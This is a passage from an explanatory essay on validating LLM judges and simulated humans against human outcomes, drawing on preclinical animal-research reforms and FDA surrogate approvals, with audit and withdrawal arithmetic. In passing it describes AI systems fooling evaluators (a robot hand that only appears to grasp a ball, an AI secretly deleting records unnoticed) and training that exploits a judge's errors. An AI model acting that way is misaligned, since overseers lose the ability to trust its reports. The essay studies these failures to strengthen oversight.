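How often a judge misses an error depends on accuracy as well as similarity. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that two models each accept a false claim, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept it as

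p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, the other accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, then 0.5% of false claims will get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers found for models' written verdicts, this rises to 2.1%. If the less accurate model accepts every false claim that the more accurate one does, it rises to 5%.

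A common precaution is to choose a judge from a different family of models. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, using different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate judge from the same family could therefore be better than a less accurate one from a different family.

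Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information, and that the best single judge outperformed the panel. Carro and colleagues found no reliable gain from increasing a panel of LLM judges from three to seven.

These studies measured errors that models share with other models, not errors they share with people. A person may catch a mistake that every model in a panel misses, so a test that uses LLM judges to predict what human reviewers would miss can overestimate those misses as well as underestimate them.

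### What people say and what they would say if they knew more

A simulated human can be designed to predict either what a person would actually say or what that person would say if they understood the facts better. In an experiment that Dario Amodei and colleagues described in 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people approved because it looked like a successful grasp. A simulated human should approve this behaviour too if it predicts actual judgments, but should reject it if it predicts informed ones.

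| Purpose | What to predict | Human data to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Find out when overseers would be fooled | The verdict they would give at work, mistakes included | Verdicts from similar people with the same time, tools and information |
| Train an AI system to do what people want | The verdict they would give if they understood what the system had done | Verdicts from people who have seen checked facts or the real outcome |

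Ordinary preference labels are data for the first purpose, but developers often use them for the second. Asking people to think longer or hear more arguments doesn't necessarily solve this. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 42% of people were still wrong after a debate. People who questioned a single adviser became more confident (from 57 to 73 out of 100) but no more accurate.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to get from actual judgments to informed ones. They describe behaviour as a set of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and assume that a person's feedback adds up the value of each feature the person believes is present:

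feedback = sum of (believed strength of each feature × its value to the person)

true value = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its value to the person)

Suppose someone gives the hand 10 points because they believe it grasped the ball, when it was only in front of the ball. Ordinary training would reward the hand for that position. A developer who knew what the person believed could instead infer that a grasp is worth 10 points and that this attempt is worth nothing.

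The method can recover only values that affect the feedback. If an AI system secretly deletes records and the evaluator never suspects it, no amount of feedback will show how much the evaluator would mind. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Their work is theoretical and assumes the developer already has a suitable model of the evaluator's beliefs, which they suggest building from the internal representations of large AI models. To check such a model, a developer would need to ask people what they think happened, separately from whether they approve.

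### When informed people disagree

Even with a perfect account of the facts, informed people may judge differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages. They had practised together with the same scoring guide, but only about 27% of the variation in their scores came from differences between the responses. They disagreed most about responses concerning hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about those concerning ADHD.

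Much of the disagreement was consistent. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5 for making the chatbot's limits clear, because they didn't explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. A colleague thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to offer therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that this colleague gave a 4.

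Those two scores average 3, so a simulated expert trained to predict the average would agree with neither psychiatrist. Jafari and colleagues therefore recommend methods that preserve experts' disagreements. For a simulated expert, that means keeping each person's scores separate and recording their reasons. A clearer scoring guide could have specified the score for a response that lacked a reminder, but someone would still have had to decide whether the reminder mattered. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is in the profession.

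### Tasks that nobody can check

All the experiments that measured judges' accuracy needed someone who already knew the right answer. Many follow a design called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, and experts then check the result. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no current experiment can fully reproduce the most important situation, where the AI system is more capable than any available expert.

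On such a task, a developer could still ask people for their verdicts and check whether a simulated human predicts them. But nobody could tell which verdicts were mistakes, so the developer couldn't measure how often people had been fooled. If the simulated human was meant to predict informed judgments instead, the developer would have none to check it against.

The best available evidence would come from tasks of increasing difficulty that experts can still check. If, as the tasks got harder, simulated and human overseers kept making the same mistakes, there would be some reason to expect the pattern to continue, though it could change. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games, including debate, in which oversight became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger. Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped less when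 the judge was too weak. If a simulated and a human overseer both approved an answer that no expert could check, they might both be right, or they might both have fallen for the same argument.

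## What checks would catch a failing proxy?

Where people can eventually find out the right answer, a developer can detect most of the failures described so far, but no single check detects them all. Medical researchers have added checks in response to failures like those of NXY-059 and the heart rhythm drugs, and some of these checks worked much better than others.

### Randomisation and blinding

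In 2010 researchers published the ARRIVE guidelines, a checklist of what a paper on an animal experiment should report. More than 1,000 journals have endorsed them. *Reporting quality in preclinical animal experimental research in 2009 and 2018* (Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues, 2022) compares 250 papers from 2009, before the guidelines, with 250 from 2018. All had an author at a Danish university.

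| Papers that mention | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 24.0% | 40.8% |
| Random assignment, with the method used | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| Blinded assessment of results | 23.6% | 38.0% |
| Blinded conduct of the experiment | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| A calculation of how many animals were needed | 3.2% | 14.0% |
| Conflicts of interest | 37.6% | 90.4% |

The biggest improvement was in conflict-of-interest statements, which an author can add in one sentence without changing the experiment. A bare mention of randomisation is also easy to add. *Preclinical pancreatic cancer mouse models for treatment with small molecule inhibitors* reviewed 297 papers on mice with cancer and found that 195 mentioned randomisation but only 11 fully described it. The *European Society of Sexual Medicine consensus statement* reports that making the checklist compulsory has not solved the problem either.

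Most evidence suggests that random assignment and blinded assessment matter. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* describes an analysis of animal studies of multiple sclerosis. Average effects were twice as large in studies without random assignment, and about 40% larger when the people assessing the animals knew which had been treated. *A methodological review with meta-epidemiological analysis of preclinical systematic reviews with meta-analyses* found no link between a study's methods and the size of its effects. But many of the reviews it drew on had given all their studies the same rating, which left little to compare.

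### More than one laboratory

A well-run experiment can produce a result that holds only in one laboratory. Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, used data from 440 animal studies to simulate experiments in one or several laboratories. Spreading the same number of animals over two to four laboratories raised the chance that a study's confidence interval contained the true effect by up to 42 percentage points. Using more animals in a single laboratory lowered that chance, because the interval narrowed around a value that was wrong for other laboratories. The same problem arises when a company adds more test questions to an evaluation scored by an LLM judge with a consistent bias.

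Real experiments run in several laboratories also find smaller effects than those run in one. *A systematic assessment of preclinical multilaboratory studies* (Hunniford, Grudniewicz and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 multi-laboratory studies with 100 single-laboratory studies of the same treatments. The single-laboratory effects were larger by 0.72 standard deviations on average (95% interval 0.43 to 1). The multi-laboratory studies also took more precautions against bias, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from using several laboratories.

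The most ambitious of these projects is the Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN), in which six US laboratories tested six stroke treatments on 2,615 rodents. *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* (Lamb, Nagarkatti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coordinating centre assigned the animals at random and sent out drugs and placebos in identical vials, so that surgeons couldn't favour one group. Researchers at other laboratories scored videos of the animals without knowing which treatment each had received. Every animal got an ear tag on arrival, so a laboratory couldn't secretly drop one that did badly.

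The network also dropped treatments early, under rules set in advance. It dropped three after the second of four stages and two more after the third, leaving only uric acid, which neutralises free radicals, as NXY-059 was supposed to do. Uric acid improved the animals' performance on the main behavioural test, but Medical Xpress' *Research team describes new preclinical system to better turn lab discoveries* (2023) reports no sign of benefit on the secondary measures. The researchers recommended more animal studies before a trial in stroke patients.

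An earlier human trial of uric acid had found no overall benefit. According to *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*, uric acid seemed to help 45 patients whose clots doctors had removed mechanically, the situation SPAN imitated. The researchers only picked out this subgroup afterwards, so the benefit may have been chance. Leira, Planas and colleagues (2023), in *Uric Acid*, argue that success in a large human trial would confirm SPAN's value. Such a success would be encouraging, but one trial couldn't show whether SPAN had wrongly rejected any of the other five treatments.

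Sueur concludes from such projects that careless experiments are not the main reason animal results fail in patients, because careful experiments shrink the effects instead of making the results more reliable. But a smaller effect may well be more accurate. If a drug does nothing for patients, an animal experiment that finds a 5% benefit is a better guide than one that finds 40%. The careful ALS experiments found almost no effects in mice, and trials of three of the drugs found the same in people.

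### Approval for a stated use

Regulators can accept a test for one purpose without endorsing it for others. A test's context of use is its stated purpose, together with the population and conditions for which it has been validated. Pratt, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *BAP editorial*, warn that without such limits, psychiatry researchers have treated tests designed to screen for drugs as models of a disorder and used them to study its biology.

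The FDA is now applying this approach to alternatives to animal testing, such as computer models and organ chips (small devices containing living human cells). In April 2025 it published a roadmap for reducing animal tests. According to FDA figures cited in Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), developing an antibody drug typically takes 144 monkeys or other primates at up to $50,000 each, which comes to as much as $7.2 million.

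In September 2026 the FDA replaced terms like "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests", which include non-animal methods. The agency explained that the rule doesn't ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence (FDA, 2026). Developers still have to show that a particular method works for a particular purpose. The FDA also launched a database of specific uses of the new methods, starting with 25 examples. RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* reports that scaling up the new methods and getting different countries to accept them remain difficult.

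Accepting a proxy can take a lot of evidence. In a test on 27 drugs, one liver chip flagged 87% of those that harm the liver and none of those that don't. By October 2026 the FDA had still not qualified the chip, that is, formally accepted it for a stated use. Caution is reasonable with so few drugs. Even if 13 of the 27 had been harmless, flagging none of them would be compatible with a true false alarm rate of about 21%.

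Regulators also need a way to reverse a mistake. The FDA can withdraw a drug that received accelerated approval if its confirmatory trial fails, but withdrawal can take years. The agency approved Makena in 2011 because the drug appeared to reduce premature births, a surrogate for babies' health. A larger trial, reported in 2019, found no benefit on either measure, yet Makena stayed on the market until 2023.

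### A sequence of checks for a simulated judge

Suppose the company with the customer-support assistant wants an LLM judge to choose between versions of the assistant's instructions. It should start by writing down the context of use: the judge will compare instructions for answering refund and delivery questions in English, with the assistant running on its current model. Changing the model or the language, or using the scores in training, would require new approval. Without such limits, people tend to use success in one setting to justify much broader uses. Hullman and colleagues mention researchers who found that language models behaved like people in trust games and concluded that the models could be used to study human trust in general.

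Next, the company chooses its human reference, which here is the share of customers whose problem is really solved. It also decides how large an error it can accept, which should depend on how serious a wrong decision would be. With too few customers, even a perfect prediction could not pass. If about 65% of problems are solved, the precision formula that Shao and colleagues use for simulated experiments gives a minimum of about 12,300 customers per version for a margin of one percentage point, or 3,100 for two.

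The company has to fix this margin before it sees any results. In their reanalysis of GPT-4's predictions, Shao and colleagues estimated how often a simulation that ignored the treatments would pass by luck where a prediction of no effect failed. With the margin fixed in advance, they expected this for about 1.6 of the 156 effects. Choosing a margin for each effect after seeing the predictions would have raised the expected number to about 49.

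The human data should also be new to the judge. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that a simulated society may seem to develop a pattern spontaneously when the language model is really repeating a study from its training text. The company can avoid this by using its own unpublished A/B tests and withholding some of them from the people who write the judge's prompt.

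Asking a model what it remembers is less reliable. Shao and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised one of their published experiments in all 20 attempts but never reproduced the survey figure that the experiment was based on. A result might still influence a model that doesn't repeat it when asked.

The test set should include some changes already known to help, some known to do nothing and some known to harm. Pratt and colleagues recommend a similar test for animal models, using drugs that work in patients. For the support assistant, a helpful change might be adding a missing refund deadline. To test a change that does nothing, the company can compare the assistant with itself. For a harmful change, it can use the version whose accurate but very long replies made customers give up.

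If the judge prefers that version, it has failed. The company might tell the judge to penalise unnecessary length, but would then need to test the revised judge on other harmful changes. Otherwise the company would learn only that the judge now gets this example right.

The company then compares the judge's scores with customer outcomes across many changes. Human reviewers should also label replies from both versions in each comparison, without knowing which version wrote them, and the company should calculate the judge's accuracy separately for each version. As in SPAN, it has to account for every conversation, including any that ended early or produced an error.

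A combined average can hide a large error in one subgroup, as Shao and colleagues found when they checked GPT-4o's counts of the facts mentioned in simulated group discussions. A human coder, who didn't know which groups had a facilitator, recounted the facts in 15 groups. The average difference between the two counts was only 0.07 facts. But among the five groups simulated with one particular model, the coder found 0.67 fewer facts than GPT-4o in groups without a facilitator and 0.50 more in groups with one, so GPT-4o had underestimated the facilitator's effect by 1.17 facts. Five groups are too few to estimate this error precisely.

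If the company later trains the assistant on the judge's scores, it has to repeat these checks on the trained assistant's replies. Reviewers should label new replies at several points during training, so the company can stop if human ratings start to fall while the judge's scores are still rising.

Checks must continue after release. As Schultzberg points out, the link between scores and outcomes could weaken for changes released on the judge's score alone without affecting the results of the remaining A/B tests. The company therefore needs to A/B test a random sample of the changes it would otherwise release on the score alone. It should also have people review a random sample of conversations, because customers who complain may not be typical of those who were harmed.

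Finally, the company should decide before release what would make it stop using the judge. It should suspend the approval if the judge's underlying model is updated or the audits find too many harmful conversations, and repeat the checks before restoring it. The company will also need enough trained reviewers to take over, or it may be tempted to keep a judge it knows is failing.

### What each check can miss

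A judge can pass one of these checks and still have a serious fault that another would reveal.

| Failure | A check that can catch it | A check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge or simulated user resembles people but doesn't predict what helps them | Compare effects on scores and on people across many changes | Ask people to tell simulated responses from real ones |
| The model remembers published results | Test it on unpublished human data | Test it on well-known experiments |
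| The judge's errors differ between systems | Have people label replies from each system and calculate accuracy separately | Calculate one accuracy figure for all replies |
| Training exploits the judge's errors (overoptimisation) | Collect new human judgments of the trained system's replies | Measure accuracy on replies written before training |
| The judge works poorly for some groups | Compare it with enough people from each group | Compare it with the average user |
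| The link between scores and outcomes changes over time (drift) | Audit released changes and conversations at random | Rely on validation from before release |

Many validation studies use only the weaker checks. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed language-model simulations of social behaviour and found that researchers often judged the simulations by whether the results looked realistic, or by measures only loosely connected to the process they wanted to study.

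Random audits after release could eventually reveal any of the failures in the table, but only after the failure had affected real users. They also wouldn't show whether the cause was, for example, drift or a group whose judgments the simulated judge had never predicted well. So the earlier checks are worth doing even if the company plans a large audit.

### How many conversations to audit

Suppose reviewers examine 60 random conversations and find no harm. A harmful conversation here might be one in which the assistant wrongly told a customer that they couldn't get a refund. If a share h of all conversations is harmful, the chance of finding none in n random audits is

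(1 − h)^n

If the true harm rate were 5%, the chance of 60 clean audits in a row would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Sixty clean audits rule out rates above about 5% with 95% confidence, but they don't rule out a rate of 4%. After n audits with no harm found, the highest rate that remains possible at that confidence level is about 3/n.

| Random audits, no harm found | Harm rate still possible at 95% confidence | Harmed customers per 10,000 conversations at that rate | Chance of finding at least one case if the true rate is 1% |
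|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | nearly 100% |

The result is much weaker for small groups. If a tenth of the customers are not fluent in English, about six of the 60 audits will involve them, and six clean audits are compatible with a harm rate of 39%. The company can audit more conversations from this group and then adjust for the oversampling when it calculates the overall rate.

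The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they review. If they notice only half of them, the true rate could still be nearly 10% after 60 clean audits. Where reviewers can't tell a good answer from a persuasive wrong one, a clean audit may be very weak evidence.

A withdrawal rule needs similar arithmetic. Suppose the company considers a harm rate of 1% acceptable and 5% unacceptable, and stops using the judge if 60 audits reveal two or more harmful conversations. The company then has an 81% chance of withdrawing the judge at a harm rate of 5%, but also a 12% chance at 1%. If it repeats the 60 audits every month, it will probably withdraw an acceptable judge at least once within a year. With 300 audits and a threshold of eight harmful conversations, the chance of withdrawal is about 98% at the unacceptable rate and 1% at the acceptable one.

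Auditing whole changes takes longer because A/B tests are noisy. In Schultzberg's example, changes released on the score alone should raise the share of problems solved by about 0.38 points on average, but each A/B test has a standard error of 0.3 points, so a single test can't reliably distinguish the expected gain from no gain. Averaging twenty tests would estimate the mean gain to within about 0.16 points, which is enough to notice that the changes had stopped helping.

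A company that considered 200 changes a year would release only about 27 of them based on the judge's score. If it audited a fifth of those, it would need more than three years to collect twenty results. Unless a company makes a great many changes, it has to audit most of the ones it releases this way, at least at first.

### Which uses need the most evidence?

Screening ideas requires the least evidence, as long as people test the ideas that pass, because the judge only has to pass good ideas at a higher rate than bad ones. The company should also test some of the ideas the judge rejected, or it will never notice the good ones among them.

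A company that uses a judge's simulated judgments to enlarge a human sample needs more human data but not necessarily a better judge, because statistical calibration corrects the judge's average error. If the judge is uninformative, the company has wasted some effort but can still rely on the human answers.

A judge used as a training reward has to meet a higher standard, because training pushes the model toward answers that the judge overrates. The company needs new human judgments throughout training, including separate checks on unusual users.

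Simulated judgments need the most evidence when they give final approval, because no person checks the decision before it affects someone. Examples include releasing a change without an A/B test and letting an agent take a risky action without human review. For frequent decisions with small, reversible consequences, a track record across many similar changes may be enough, together with random audits and a withdrawal rule.

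A company can seldom collect enough evidence about rare, severe harms. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one decision in 100,000 causes a disaster, it would have to audit about 300,000 decisions and find no disasters. Tests with actions known to be dangerous can reveal some failures sooner, but they can't measure how often unexpected failures will occur. A person should keep the final say over decisions that could cause such harms, even though people make mistakes too.

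### Does this cost as much as using people?

Checking a simulated judge can take more human reviews than the judge saves. Suppose that without the judge, a company would have people review 1,000 replies for each change. Validating the judge takes 10,000 human reviews, and checking each later change takes another 200. For ten changes, the company needs 12,000 human reviews with the judge and 10,000 without it. For 100 changes, it needs 30,000 with the judge and 100,000 without it.

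The saving depends on reusing the validation across versions. If the judge's accuracy might differ for each new version, the company could need about 1,350 labelled replies from each version to check it, as in Schultzberg's earlier example. Having people review the 1,000 replies instead would then be cheaper.

Skipping the checks can also be expensive. Patrick Lyden, who led SPAN, told Borfitz in an interview that rigorous animal research is "less expensive than doing things the wrong way" (*Multi-Lab Preclinical Model Aims To Solve The Reproducibility Crisis*, 2023). Lyden has an interest in saying so, but skipping the checks may lead to a failed trial as large as that of NXY-059. A chatbot company risks less money on each decision, so the case for extensive testing is weaker when a mistake would be minor and easy to reverse.

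Simulated judges are most likely to be worthwhile in training, which can require far more judgments than people could supply. In Ye and Benton's experiments, even training with a regularly updated judge needed far fewer expert judgments than training on the expert's scores alone. For a decision that a company makes only a few times a year, the objection is usually right, and the company should just ask people.
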